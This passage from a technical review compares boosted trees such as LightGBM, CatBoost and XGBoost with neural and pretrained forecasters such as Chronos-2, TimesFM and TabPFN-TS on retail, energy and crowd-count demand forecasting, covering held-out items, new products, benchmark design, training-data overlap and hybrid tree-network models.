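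On five of the data sets, they then trained both models without a fifth of the items and forecast those items from their recent sales. They also refitted LightGBM without the item label. The table gives the error on that fifth of the items (WRMSSE, the M5 measure), first with the items in the training data and then without them:

| Data set | Neural model | LightGBM with label | LightGBM without label |
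|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.667 → 0.678 | 0.673 → 0.731 | 0.730 → 0.732 |
| Snack crackers | 0.614 → 0.626 | 0.591 → 0.753 | 0.650 → 0.663 |
| Breakfast at the Frat | 0.538 → 0.546 | 0.532 → 0.843 | 0.542 → 0.603 |
| M5 | 0.822 → 0.862 | 0.835 → 0.918 | 0.841 → 0.851 |
| Favorita | 0.699 → 0.709 | 0.728 → 0.899 | 0.754 → 0.797 |

The largest increases, given earlier, were 0.040 for the neural model, 0.311 for LightGBM with the label and 0.061 for LightGBM without it. With the label, LightGBM's forecasts for the held-out items also added up to only 66% to 93% of actual sales, compared with 85% to 105% without the label and 89% to 104% for the neural model. LightGBM may have forecast too little because its splits on the label pick out items that sell more than their lags suggest, and a new item would always be grouped with the rest. Iyer and Dabbeeru did not test this explanation.

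The small loss without the label is partly misleading. On cheese, LightGBM's error on held-out items was the same with and without the label. The loss shrank only because LightGBM without the label was already that inaccurate on items it had trained on. Averaged over the five data sets, LightGBM trailed the neural model on held-out items by 0.145 with the label and by 0.045 without it. The version without the label also trailed by 0.035 when all the items were in the training data, so only about 0.01 of its 0.045 gap comes from the items being new.

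The label-free LightGBM also had two disadvantages that have little to do with learned representations. Its settings had been tuned for the version with the label, and it forecast units directly, while the neural model forecast sales relative to each item's recent level. Retuning LightGBM and scaling its target the same way might have closed more of the gap.

Results were similar when Iyer and Dabbeeru held out a fifth of the stores. LightGBM lost 0.205 on the breakfast data, 0.102 on snack crackers and 0.047 on cheese, but only about 0.02 on M5 and Favorita. The neural model lost at most 0.022. They did not repeat this test without labels.

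They never ran the network without its carried state, and their other tests of the state are less direct. Cutting the history to the last few periods raised the error on all nine data sets, so the network uses more than the latest sales. But the state at the end of the forecast period predicted later sales only slightly better than the state at the start, with an $R^2$ 0.01 to 0.04 higher.

### Which items suit which model

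Among items that both models had trained on, neither had a clear overall lead. Iyer and Dabbeeru also compared them by type of item, using the year before each forecast to classify the items. The table counts the data sets on which one model was clearly more accurate than the other:

| Type of item | Neural model ahead | LightGBM ahead |
|---|---|---|
| First sale less than 26 weeks ago | 6 | 1 |
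| Longer history | 3 | 6 |
| Slow sellers | 5 | 4 |
| Fast sellers | 3 | 6 |
| Price never cut | 5 | 3 |
| Price cut in at least a quarter of periods | 2 | 6 |

The first row fits the held-out results, since an item with a few weeks of sales has few training rows from which to learn its label. LightGBM's wins are harder to interpret. For longer histories, fast sellers and frequent price cuts alike, LightGBM led on the same six data sets, the breakfast data and five Dominick's categories, while the neural model led on M5 and Favorita. Because the data cover only four retailers, this pattern could reflect differences between retailers as much as differences between items. Iyer and Dabbeeru also chose four of the Dominick's categories because an early, untuned version of their network did badly on them.

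The two models made different errors, so averaging their forecasts helped. Iyer and Dabbeeru scored the forecasts for each data set in three ways: for stores and larger totals, for items, and for sales summed over the whole forecast period. The plain average had the lowest error in 22 of these 27 cases and was never the worst. On later periods that they kept out of the final runs, it was best on only three of eight data sets but again never the worst.

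For held-out items, however, the neural model alone was clearly more accurate on all five data sets than the average of its forecasts and LightGBM's. LightGBM's low forecasts pulled the average down to between 78% and 96% of actual sales. Iyer and Dabbeeru therefore recommend the average for most items and the neural model alone for items not yet in the training data. They had also planned to use the neural model alone for every item with less than 26 weeks of history, but this was no better than the average on eight data sets and worse on snack crackers.

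Averaging LightGBM with a different network also helps. For single items in single stores, LightGBM averaged with the pretrained forecaster TimesFM matched or beat the original pair on four data sets and did worse on five. This version of TimesFM used the price and promotion plan through a linear model, fitted to groups of 2,048 series, and forecast what the linear model left unexplained.

The pretrained forecasters did less well on their own. The table gives errors averaged over all levels, from single items to total sales:

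| Data set | Average of the two tuned models | LightGBM | TimesFM with plan | TimesFM | Chronos-Bolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | 0.658 | 0.697 | 0.982 | 0.964 | 1.184 |
| Favorita | 0.403 | 0.448 | 0.501 | 0.518 | 0.595 |
| Soft drinks | 0.650 | 0.680 | 0.770 | 0.909 | 0.976 |
| Breakfast at the Frat | 0.469 | 0.494 | 0.482 | 0.691 | 0.722 |

The plan cut TimesFM's error by 30% on the breakfast data, enough to beat LightGBM, but did not help on M5. The most recent pretrained model, Mistral's Timestral, had an error of 13.9 on painkillers when given the plan, compared with 0.72 for TimesFM. Iyer and Dabbeeru averaged Timestral's 21 quantiles to get a single forecast, and a few extreme upper quantiles dominated the average. They ran the pretrained models without tuning.

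Iyer and Dabbeeru did not score pretrained forecasters separately on held-out items. These models might do comparatively well there, because every item is new to them.

### Amazon's forests for new products

The held-out items in that study had recent sales for the models to use. Iyer and Dabbeeru did not test products on their first day, when there are no past sales. For these, the model has to rely on what the seller already knows about the product, such as its category, brand and price. Trees handle these columns easily. If cheap snacks tend to sell well in their first month, a split on category and another on price put a new cheap snack in a leaf with earlier ones. *New Fashion Products Performance Forecasting* (2025), a survey, reports that early work on new clothing used XGBoost and random forests with category, color and fabric as columns.

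Amazon did the same on a much larger scale in the early 2010s, when it used random forests for products with little or no sales history. Januschowski and colleagues call this the hardest forecasting problem in Amazon's retail business. The alternative was to group similar products and forecast a new one as a weighted combination of them. A forest replaced these separate steps with one model trained on all products. *The history of Amazon's forecasting algorithm*, published by Amazon Science, lists demand, sales, product category and page views among the sources of the forest's input features.

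The forests needed several changes to work on Amazon's catalog. Many columns apply only to some products, such as the binding of a book or the platform of a video game, so Amazon added a branch for missing values to the splits. When a row still stopped partway down a tree, the forecast sampled past outcomes from the training rows below that point. Every tree contributed the same number of samples. Otherwise, trees where the row stopped after one or two uninformative splits would have dominated the forecast, because they had the most training rows to draw from.

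Amazon used random forests to forecast product demand until 2015, according to *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025). Neural networks replaced them, but the feed-forward and recurrent networks that interns tested in the summers of 2014 and 2015 did not beat the forest. According to Amazon Science, the breakthrough was a feed-forward network trained directly on the quantile loss, the measure Amazon cared about, over several forecast horizons at once. That network still used the forest's hand-made features, so variables learned from raw sales histories cannot explain its advantage.

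Only the next generation, the recurrent and convolutional networks that Amazon published in 2018, removed the hand-made columns. Amazon Science reports that a single such network outperformed a dozen older systems, but for fast-moving products, not new ones. It also credits the switch to networks with a 15-fold improvement in accuracy, without naming the measure or the baseline. Amazon's history is therefore good evidence that networks can replace forests after years of work, but weak evidence that learned representations were the reason, especially for new products.

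### Recent tests on products without sales

*RAID* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 methods on nine data sets of sales, job demand and Wikipedia traffic, once with each item's history and once without it. Its neural system, also called RAID, uses a pretrained language model to find existing items with similar descriptions. The system averages those items' past curves after removing differences in scale, uses a small network to predict the new item's scale, and then corrects the resulting forecast with another network. It predicts scale separately because similar items can sell in very different quantities, as with two versions of Amazon's Echo Dot speaker that had nearly identical descriptions but weekly sales that differed by a factor of 112.

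The table gives the average rank of some of the methods, where 1 is best:

| Method | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| RAID | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| LightGBM | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| TiDE (neural) | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| DeepAR | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| TimesFM | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Chronos | 3.8 | 7.8 |

LightGBM ranked second without history, ahead of every neural forecaster except RAID, and first with history. On M5, where items have category codes but no written descriptions, it beat RAID in both tests. The two pretrained forecasters fell to the lower ranks without history because they take only past values as input. LightGBM's inputs came partly from a neural network, since Arunkumar and colleagues gave the trained models the same numerical summaries of the product descriptions that RAID uses.

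All of these forecasts are rough. On M5 without history, LightGBM's symmetric percentage error was 1.15 out of a maximum of 2, equivalent to forecasting 37 units when 10 sell. With history, the error was 1.10, hardly better, and the score for LightGBM's full range of forecasts was worse than without history. That is implausible if both tests used the same items and dates, so it is safer to read the table's two columns separately than to compare them.

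Trees did worse than a neural model at forecasting whole sales curves in *Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The study forecasts weekly orders for 86 Intel processors from launch onward. Its neural model generates many possible future curves from the product's attributes, the curves of similar earlier products, and any sales so far. Over the first eight weeks ahead, the model's average error was 14,500 units, against 21,000 for a quantile regression forest, a close relative of Amazon's method. A statistical method that also uses the curves of earlier products had an error of 17,200, so the forest may have done worse partly because it made poor use of those curves.

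Zhou and colleagues tested this more directly on a second task, forecasting how many likes open language models would collect on Hugging Face after their first five days of attention. The neural model's error was 0.38 and the forest's was 0.49. The neural model's error rose to 0.43 without the curves of similar language models, and to 0.40 without the attributes. The curves therefore account for nearly half of the gap to the forest. However, the test covered only 12 language models and did not include boosted trees.

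## Pretrained forecasters against trees fitted to each data set

Most of the neural forecasters described so far started from random weights and learned from the same data as the trees. The developers of a pretrained forecaster have already fitted its weights to millions of other series. To forecast item A, the shop passes in the item's recent sales, and the network returns a forecast with no further training. Researchers call this zero-shot forecasting. The network computes its internal variables, such as a recent trend or a weekly contrast, using weights that the shop's data never influenced.

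Boosted trees have to be fitted from scratch to each data set because their splits are thresholds in the units of one table. A test such as "mean of the last 7 days above 4" doesn't transfer to electricity load. But a fitted tree model has learned from every row of its table, which for M5 means 30,490 series over about five years, while a pretrained network uses only as much of a new data set's history as fits into its input.

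### How Chronos-2 makes a forecast

Amazon's Chronos-2 is a transformer with 120 million parameters that accepts covariates as well as past values. It first rescales each series by its own history. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that history, each value becomes

$$\tilde y_t=\sinh^{-1}\left(\frac{y_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

The inverse hyperbolic sine barely changes small numbers and compresses large ones, much as a logarithm does. Item A's first week has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2.4, so a day with 10 units becomes 1.3. A later day with 100 units would become 4.3, although it lies 38 standard deviations above the mean. After forecasting, the model reverses both steps, so its forecasts can exceed the largest value in its training data.

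The network then cuts each series into non-overlapping patches of 16 steps. Each patch also holds the position of every step and a mask that marks which values exist, and a small network turns these 48 numbers into one vector. The days to be forecast get patches too. For a planned price, these patches hold the real future values. For sales, they hold zeros, and the mask marks them as missing.

The model then alternates between two kinds of attention layer. Time attention links the patches of a single series, over up to 8,192 past steps. Group attention links different series at the same patch position, and the user decides which series form a group. If item A's sales, price and promotion flag form one group, the vector for next week's sales can draw on the vector for next week's price. Group attention can also combine past prices and sales, and time attention can pass the result to later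 patches. Adding item B to the group would let the two items' forecasts share information. When Ansari and colleagues switched group attention off, the skill score on *fev-bench* fell by 4.1 percentage points.

A final layer turns the vectors for the future sales patches into 21 quantiles per step, all in one pass.

Chronos-2 still relies on some feature engineering. When there is a single target, it replaces each category of a text covariate with a number based on the target's values for that category, as analysts often do with item labels when preparing data for trees. It has no input for fixed attributes such as an item's brand, which a tree takes as an ordinary column. It captures delayed effects best when the delay is under about 30 steps, whereas an analyst can give a tree a lag of any length.

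### Training on invented relationships

Ansari and colleagues trained Chronos-2 on about 50 million real series, many of them mixtures of a smaller number of originals. None of the real series had covariates, so the model learned to use covariates such as prices and weather forecasts entirely from artificial data.

To make this data, a program draws a few series from random formulas, such as a trend plus a weekly cycle, an autoregression or exponential smoothing. It then links them with a random function. Some functions act within a single time step, using random weighted sums or a small random network. Others act with a delay, so that one series affects another several steps later. The program produced about 12 million groups of 2 to 32 linked series.

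Suppose that in one artificial group, "sales" equals a slow trend minus twice a "price" series, and in the next it equals a trend plus half the price. Because no fixed price effect fits both groups, Chronos-2 can forecast both well only if it estimates the effect from the history it receives, and training favors weights that do this. Researchers call this in-context learning. A tree model estimates the price effect during fitting and stores it in its leaves, while Chronos-2 estimates it again for each forecast.

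Ansari and colleagues retrained the network on parts of its training data and scored each version on *fev-bench*. The skill scores are for versions that had gone through only the first of two training stages:

| Training data | Skill, point error | Skill, quantile error |
|---|---|---|
| Real and artificial series | 35.2% | 46.9% |
| Artificial series only | 32.9% | 44.9% |
| Real series only | 28.9% | 41.9% |

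The version trained only on artificial series, without any real sales or electricity records, was just 2.3 points worse on point error. Most of the benefit of pretraining on this benchmark therefore does not depend on knowledge of particular industries.

### The scores on fev-bench

*fev-bench* contains 100 tasks built from 96 data sets, and 46 of the tasks have covariates. Energy supplies 26 of the data sets, retail and cloud computing 20 each, and the rest cover economics, health, transport and nature. Shchur and colleagues tested each model on up to 20 successive periods per task. The table gives skill scores for some of the 21 models:

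| Model | Fitted on | Skill, point error | Skill, quantile error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Other series | 35.5% | 47.3% |
| TiRex | Other series | 30.0% | 42.6% |
| TabPFN-TS | Artificial tables | 29.8% | 41.5% |
| CatBoost | The task itself | 23.7% | 23.0% |
| LightGBM | The task itself | 21.7% | 21.0% |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) | The task itself | 20.5% | 32.2% |
| PatchTST | The task itself | 18.4% | 30.1% |

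CatBoost had the best point score of any model fitted to the task, but Chronos-2 scored 11.8 points higher. Chronos-2's error was about 15% lower than CatBoost's on the benchmark's geometric average, and its win rate was 87.2%, against 52.4% for CatBoost. Ansari and colleagues report 95% intervals, from resampling the tasks, of 31.6% to 39.5% for Chronos-2's skill score and 18.9% to 28.2% for CatBoost's. The intervals for CatBoost, LightGBM and TFT overlap heavily, so the order of these three is uncertain.

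TFT and PatchTST also compute learned variables from raw history, but when trained on only one task's data, they had no lower point error than the trees. The models that did clearly better had learned their representations from other data.

Chronos-2 led CatBoost by 24.3 points on quantile error, and even TFT was well ahead of the trees. Part of this gap probably comes from the recursive strategy noted earlier, which produces one forecast per step, so the spread has to be calculated separately. Trees built specifically for quantiles won M5's uncertainty track.

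### What the trees were given

The trees on *fev-bench* had more than default features. For each task, a grid search chose whether to difference or rescale the target, which helps with trends, and which transformations of the lags to add. Rules based on the data's frequency set the lags and time columns. Ansari and colleagues also refitted all the task-specific models for every test period. Neither group mentions tuning the trees' depth, their number or the learning rate.

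Covariates are a bigger concern. Neither group mentions them when describing the tree models, and *FETS Benchmark* states that the fitted models on *fev-bench*, including CatBoost and TFT, ran without them. If so, the trees had no price, promotion or weather columns on the 46 tasks that supply covariates. Ansari and colleagues show an example in which a shop's "open" flag lets Chronos-2 forecast a closure and the reopening. A tree can do the same with one split on that column, but only if it is given the column.

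TiRex is then the better comparison, because it also uses only the target's own history. It led CatBoost by 6.3 points on point error, so its errors were about 8% lower. About half of Chronos-2's lead would therefore remain if neither model used covariates.

On the 42 tasks whose covariates change over time, supplying the covariates raised TabPFN-TS's quantile skill from 34.1% to 42.5%, a 13% cut in error, and raised Chronos-2's from 40.9% to 47.0%. If covariates also cut CatBoost's point errors by 13% on those tasks, its overall skill score would, by a rough calculation, rise from 23.7% to about 28%, still more than 7 points behind Chronos-2. The gain could well be larger in retail, where promotion columns helped tree models win several contests.

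Shchur and colleagues give no scores for trees by domain or for the tasks with covariates, so readers can't tell whether trees kept up on the retail tasks. When they recomputed the averages with equal weight for each domain, CatBoost's quantile skill fell to 20.6% and Chronos-2's to 45.3%, leaving the gap almost unchanged.

The mix of tasks also differs from the settings in which trees have done best. Of the 100 tasks, 34 have a single series, although 26 of those have several target variables. A global tree model gains from pooling thousands of related series, as in M5, and has little to pool when there is only one.

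Ansari and Shchur are lead authors of both Chronos-2 and *fev-bench*, which is a reason to look for independent results. In *t0*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) describe a rival family of pretrained forecasters. In September 2026, their larger model had a quantile skill of 46.7% on *fev-bench*, third among the pretrained models they compared and 2.0 points behind the leader. Supplying covariates known in advance raised their smaller model's skill by 6.3 points over 30 tasks. They also note that models without covariates, such as TiRex, still rank near the top. They suggest that accuracy on the target's own history may matter most, or that the benchmark may not isolate the use of covariates sharply enough.

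### Energy series with well-equipped trees

*FETS Benchmark* covers 54 energy data sets, from national load and household consumption to wind farms and electricity prices, mostly recorded every 15 minutes. The researchers forecast one, two and three days ahead. For XGBoost and random forests, they generated candidate lags, added calendar columns and weather forecasts that would have been available at the time, kept the 50 most useful columns, and ran 250 tuning trials for each quantile.

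The main measure divides the root mean squared error by the average absolute value of the series. The table gives medians for some categories. "XGBoost, all steps" is a version whose trees output the whole horizon at once, while the other version forecasts recursively:

| Category | Chronos-2 with covariates | Chronos-2 without | XGBoost, recursive | XGBoost, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar output | 0.347 | 0.562 | 0.508 | 0.596 |
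| Market prices | 0.308 | 0.331 | 0.462 | 0.465 |
| Large-scale load | 0.038 | 0.041 | 0.063 | 0.052 |
| Household load | 0.791 | 0.785 | 0.985 | 0.783 |
| All nine categories | 0.472 | 0.573 | 0.611 | 0.644 |

With covariates, Chronos-2's overall median error was 23% lower than recursive XGBoost's, although Chronos-2 used at most 8,000 past steps and the trees trained on each full history. TiRex-2, a successor to TiRex that accepts covariates, matched Chronos-2 with a median error of 0.474, compared with 0.696 for random forests.

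Weather information accounts for much of this lead. Without covariates, Chronos-2 was only 6% ahead of recursive XGBoost overall and had a higher error on wind and solar output. Household load is so irregular that the choice of model hardly mattered, and the XGBoost version that outputs all steps was as accurate as Chronos-2.

Some details of the set-up put the trees at a disadvantage. The tuning used at most the last 5,000 steps of each training period, about 52 days, so it could not test whether a setting suited other seasons. The researchers did not refit the trees during the test period, while the pretrained models received fresh history for each forecast. Recursive forecasting also lets errors build up over 288 steps. These choices could explain part of the 23% gap, though the researchers put far more work into these trees than anyone put into those on *fev-bench*.

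Medians also don't show how often the trees did best. Across about 17,000 individual comparisons among 13 model set-ups, the two XGBoost versions and the random forest together had the lowest error in 19%, slightly below the 23% expected by chance if all 13 were equally good. But the trees were much less reliable. Their average ranks over the 54 series were between 8.8 and 10.8, among the worst, compared with 3.6 for Chronos-2 with covariates.

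Training Chronos-2 further on each series separately usually made it worse, and its overall median error afterwards was 0.599. Its developers recommend this extra training only for larger collections because the model can overfit.

Other energy results differ. *FETS Benchmark* cites an earlier study of electricity prices in five European markets, where models fitted to each market consistently beat every pretrained forecaster tested. The pretrained forecasters in that study had no covariates, but this may not fully explain the result, because Chronos-2 beat XGBoost on market prices in *FETS Benchmark* even without covariates.

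In one of two environmental tests, Ansari and colleagues forecast daily carbon and heat exchange between land and air at 65 sites in the summer of 2020. When given weather data, Chronos-2 was more accurate than XGBoost models fitted to each site or to all sites together. The paper does not list XGBoost's input columns, and if they held only weather data, XGBoost lacked the recent exchange values that Chronos-2 received.

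The other problem was river flow in 1,582 German catchments, scored by a measure on which 1 is perfect. Chronos-2 had a median score of 0.68 with weather data and 0.15 without, and an ensemble of recurrent networks fitted to all the catchments had 0.90. Chronos-2 matched the ensemble only after further training on the same catchments. Here, training on many closely related thirty-year series gave better forecasts than pretraining alone.

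### Crowds in Amsterdam and Melbourne

Hari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Time-Series Foundation Models for Pedestrian Crowd Count Forecasting?*, tested the opposite extreme, with only five days of data. Eleven sensors counted people every three minutes during SAIL 2025, a festival in Amsterdam. The trained models learned from the first day and forecast the second, then learned from the first two days and forecast the third, and so on.

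The trees had few advantages. Hari and colleagues gave LightGBM and CatBoost the last 120 counts, which cover six hours, and no calendar columns. The inputs for a forecast two hours ahead therefore included neither the time of day nor the count at the same time on the previous day, which was recorded 22 hours before the forecast was made. They used the same untuned settings throughout and trained a separate model for each step ahead.

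Three sensors represent busy, medium and quiet locations. When the trained models had only one day of data, Chronos-2 was the most accurate two hours ahead on all three sensors, with mean absolute errors of 35.9, 21.5 and 11.2 people. Its advantage shrank as the local data grew. With four days of training data, CatBoost was the most accurate model on the medium sensor at every horizon, with errors from 14.9 people at two hours to 40.6 at 24 hours. It also had the lowest 24-hour error on the quiet sensor. LightGBM had the lowest two-hour error on the busy sensor in three of the four rounds.

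For 24-hour forecasts on the busy sensor in the last round, repeating the previous day beat every trained and pretrained model by at least 20 people. None of the models predicted a crowd surge that followed an evening fireworks program. Adding a column for the program might have helped, though no earlier day had a surge for the models to learn from.

Hari and colleagues' Melbourne data contained eight years of hourly counts from 16 sensors, with strong daily and weekly cycles. The pretrained models did best with long histories, up to 8,192 hours for Chronos-2 and 16,000 hours for TimesFM. The trees' inputs again included only lags from the past week, with no column for the month or for holidays. The results therefore reflect differences in history length as well as in the models.

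Fitted trees also did better than pretrained forecasters in the intensive-care comparison and on most of the retail data described earlier. In both cases the trees had features chosen for the problem, and they learned from thousands of related patients or items.

### Test data in the training set

A pretrained model may have an unfair advantage if its developers trained it on the benchmark's series. Shchur and colleagues distinguish training on the test period itself, which directly inflates accuracy, from training on a series' history, which means the model is no longer forecasting an unfamiliar series.

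Developers who submit a model to *fev-bench* must report which tasks overlap with its training data. The benchmark replaces the model's scores on those tasks with the scores of Chronos-Bolt, an older pretrained model with no reported overlap. Moirai-2.0 had overlap on 28% of the tasks, TimesFM-2.5 on 10%, TiRex on 1% and Chronos-2 on none. The ranking did not change when Shchur and colleagues left out Moirai-2.0 and dropped all ten tasks with reported overlap for any remaining model.

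This system depends on honest and complete reports, and its definition of overlap excludes data at a different frequency. A model trained on hourly readings can therefore count as clean on daily totals of the same series, even though the hourly readings determine those totals.

Chronos-2 may have trained on some of the hours that Hari and colleagues used for the Melbourne test. Its real training data include hourly, daily and weekly pedestrian counts from 66 sensors, taken from a public archive, and these sensors seem likely to belong to the same Melbourne network. The Amsterdam festival is not among Chronos-2's listed sources, so that test is less likely to have this problem. There, the trees overtook Chronos-2 at several locations within four days.

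Memorized series cannot explain the overall lead on *fev-bench*, however. The version of Chronos-2 trained only on artificial data had no real series to memorize, and it still beat CatBoost by 9.2 points on point error. *FETS Benchmark* compared its data sets with the published training sources of every model and found no match, though undisclosed sources could still overlap. On the data sets least likely to have leaked, the median error was 0.38 for Chronos-2, 0.36 for TiRex-2 and 0.46 for XGBoost. The safest test is to collect forecasts before the outcomes exist, but that takes months.

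### TabPFN-TS

The networks in most of these comparisons differ from trees in that they compute learned variables and read the raw series in order. TabPFN-TS differs only in computing learned variables. It turns each series into the kind of table a tree would receive and passes it to TabPFN, the network pretrained on artificial tables.

For item A, each past day becomes one row containing the running day number, calendar columns and known covariates described earlier, but no lags or rolling averages. Thursday's row has day number 11, Thursday's calendar values and a price of $2.00, but its sales are missing. The network takes the ten past rows and the Thursday row together and uses attention to draw on past rows that resemble Thursday's. Reordering the past rows would make no difference, because only the day number records their order in time.

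On *fev-bench*, TabPFN-TS scored 6.1 points above CatBoost on point error, even though it did not read the series as a sequence and lacked the lags that the trees had. Pretraining is one possible reason. Another is that TabPFN-TS received the known covariates, while the trees may not have. A third is the running day number, from which a tree could not extrapolate. A test with the same columns for both models would distinguish between these explanations.

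Results on other benchmarks suggest how much forecasters gain from using the raw series. On GIFT-Eval, which has 97 tasks and no covariates, TabPFN-TS had a point skill of 16.6%, compared with 15.1% for PatchTST and 30.2% for Chronos-2. On a separate set of 27 tasks with mostly short histories, TabPFN-TS scored 10.5%, PatchTST 17.7% and Chronos-2 26.5%. Ansari and colleagues report no tree results for either set.

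The energy data allow a more direct comparison, because both TabPFN-TS and the trees had weather and calendar columns, and only the trees had lags. TabPFN-TS's median error over all categories was 0.491, about 20% below recursive XGBoost's. On large-scale load, where the latest values predict the next ones very well, TabPFN-TS did worse, with an error of 0.088, compared with 0.063 for recursive XGBoost and 0.038 for Chronos-2. On wind and solar output, which follows the weather forecast more than its own past, TabPFN-TS had an error of 0.390 and XGBoost 0.508.

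## Trees given learned features or a forecasting model to steer

An analyst can reverse the approach of TabPFN-TS by giving a tree the features a network has learned from the raw history. Other designs build layers out of trees, put a forecasting formula in the leaves, or combine the forecasts of trees and networks.

### A network's vector as extra columns

Suppose a network reduces item A's last 28 days to 16 numbers before forecasting. After training, the analyst freezes the network, computes the 16 numbers for every row and adds them to the table beside the lags, rolling means and prices. Boosted trees can then split on a learned variable alone or together with price.

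To measure how much the learned vector helps, the analyst fits the same tree method with and without it. Any reduction in error on later data estimates what the engineered columns lacked. Sometimes they lack information, as when the seven intensive-care summaries leave out the order of a patient's dose changes. In other tables, the information is present but in a form that trees use badly. A vector computed from 28 lags adds no information to a table that already holds them all, but one learned number close to their mean can replace dozens of splits.

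The estimate can err in either direction. A poorly trained network makes incomplete columns look complete, while a network pretrained on other series inflates the gain by bringing in outside data. Overfitting is also a problem, because the network has fitted the targets of its training rows and its vector therefore predicts those rows better than new ones. Trees fitted to the same rows then rely on the vector too much. Training the network on earlier years and the trees on later ones avoids this.

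*Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting for New England* reports such a comparison for daily demand, with 118 engineered columns and a 32-number vector from a transformer that took in the last 30 days of all 118. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy-Preserving Stability Regularization for Large-Scale Retail Demand Forecasting*, added a 16-number vector to XGBoost's lag, rolling, calendar, price, item and store columns on parts of M5. The errors are root mean squared errors, in megawatt-hours for New England and in units sold for M5:

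| Test | Engineered columns | With learned vector | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New England, CatBoost | 8,316 | 9,068 | +9.0% |
| New England, XGBoost | 9,066 | 9,208 | +1.6% |
| New England, LightGBM | 9,861 | 10,606 | +7.6% |
| New England, random forest | 11,835 | 11,645 | −1.6% |
| M5, 1,000 series, XGBoost | 1.774 | 1.781 | +0.4% |
| M5, 3,000 series, XGBoost | 1.852 | 1.850 | −0.1% |
| M5, 4,000 series, XGBoost | 1.876 | 1.882 | +0.3% |

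The vector made all three boosted-tree models worse on the New England data. The transformer had only 770 days of training data, and its own forecasts had an error of 21,294, more than twice CatBoost's. The trees and the transformer also trained on the same days, so the kind of overfitting just described may explain part of the loss in accuracy. The New England researchers conclude that the transformer is useful as a feature extractor, but their own results, from a test period of just 165 days, support that only for the random forest.

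The M5 result is more informative because the data set is larger and Li and colleagues repeated each run with three random seeds. Adding the vector changed the error by less than the variation between seeds, and the hybrid took three to seven times as long to run. However, the small network's inputs were lags, differences, and means and standard deviations over 2 to 14 days, which are close to what XGBoost already had. Its own forecasts had 7% to 9% higher error than XGBoost's. A stronger network might have learned something that XGBoost's inputs lacked.

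Vectors from a pretrained forecaster would be a harder test. März and Rasul considered giving their trees vectors from Chronos, the predecessor of Chronos-2, but chose statistical summaries of each series so that their results would not depend on the quality of the vectors.

*Boosted Embeddings for Time-Series Forecasting* (Karingula, Ramanan and colleagues, 2021) proposes DeepGB, a hybrid that learns embeddings for calendar categories, such as weekday and hour, one category at a time. Each new embedding trains on the error left by the earlier ones, whose weights stay frozen. CatBoost then fits the remaining error, so the trees correct the network's forecast but don't receive its embeddings as input features.

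On 11 of 17 series of Wikipedia page views and network traffic, DeepGB had lower error than both a recurrent network and seasonal ARIMA, a standard statistical method based on lags and differences. Karingula and colleagues did not run CatBoost alone, so the result does not show how much the embeddings helped. A tree could also learn everything in an embedding of the weekday and hour from two calendar columns.

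### Layers made of trees

Trees could also build reusable variables themselves. If a first layer of boosted trees approximated the 28-day mean, a second layer could split on it with one threshold, and the weak form of the claim would no longer hold for the combined model.

The obstacle is training the first layer, because the data has no target values for the hidden variables. Neural networks solve this with back-propagation, which computes how a small change in each hidden variable would change the final error. In a tree with constant leaves, a small change in a hidden variable almost always leaves the row in the same leaf, so the forecast does not change and the computed effect is zero.

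The deep forest, an earlier design by Zhou and Feng, avoids the problem by training every layer directly on the target. Each layer is a group of forests, and the next layer takes their predictions as inputs along with the original columns. The hidden variables are therefore early predictions of the target. They can help later layers, but the training doesn't encourage a layer to compute an intermediate quantity such as an average.

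Feng, Yu and Zhou (2018), in *Multi-Layered Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, trained the layers together. With two layers, their method works as follows:

1. Fill the hidden variables with random noise and fit very small trees to them, as a starting point.
2. Run the data through both layers and move each forecast part of the way toward the truth. If the forecast is 5 and the true value is 8, the new target might be 6.5.
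3. Train a separate set of boosted trees in reverse, to recover the hidden variables from the forecasts. If forecasts near 6.5 usually come from a hidden value near 7, then 7 becomes the target for the hidden variable.
4. Add a few boosting rounds to each layer, aimed at its new targets, and repeat from step 2.

They proved that improving a lower layer in this way also improves the one above it if the reverse trees invert the upper layer exactly and preserve distances. Trees with constant leaves cannot meet that condition, because many different inputs end in the same leaf and give the same output. The theorem gives a reason the method might work but does not guarantee that it will.

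Zhang (2021), in *Learning Multi-Layered GBDT Via Back Propagation*, back-propagates through trees by giving each leaf a linear function instead of a constant. The function's slope shows how the output responds to each input, as long as the row stays in its leaf. Training uses the slopes to adjust the hidden variables, then discards all the trees and fits new ones to the adjusted values. It repeats this up to 60 times.

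Both groups tested their methods on artificial data and on ordinary tabular tasks, such as predicting income from personal details, and Zhang also used images of handwritten digits. Neither group tested forecasting. Feng and colleagues also tried a simpler method, stacking ordinary XGBoost models on one another's predictions, and found that stacks of more than two levels overfitted severely.

Layered trees have had little influence on forecasting since, and the strong tree results described so far come mostly from standard boosting libraries. Other work, including the 2020 model NODE, replaces the trees' hard thresholds with smooth ones so that ordinary gradient training works. These models learn representations, but they are neural networks with a tree-like structure and need the same kind of training as other networks.

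### Leaves that contain a linear function

Linear leaves are useful in a single layer too, because they remove the ceiling on rising series. Each leaf holds a small regression on the lags:

$$\hat y_t = w_0 + w_1y_{t-1} + \dots + w_py_{t-p}$$

The earlier series rises by 10 a month to 450. A linear leaf fits $\hat y_t = 10 + y_{t-1}$ exactly, so it forecasts 460, 470 and so on, reaching the correct 510 after six months.

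Unlimited forecasts can also overshoot. If noise led the leaf to estimate a slope of 1.02 instead of 1, with a constant of 4.6, the line would still pass through the middle of the training data, but the forecast would reach 536 after six months.

*SETAR-Tree* (Godahewa, Webb and colleagues, 2022) builds a forecasting tree on this idea. It extends an older statistical model that switches between two linear equations when a chosen lag crosses a threshold, and repeats that switch at every node. For each lag, the tree tries 15 thresholds, fits a regression on each side of each threshold, and keeps the split with the smallest total squared error. All series share the regressions.

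A regression on each side always fits the training rows at least as well as one for the whole node, so the tree needs a rule for when to stop. It computes

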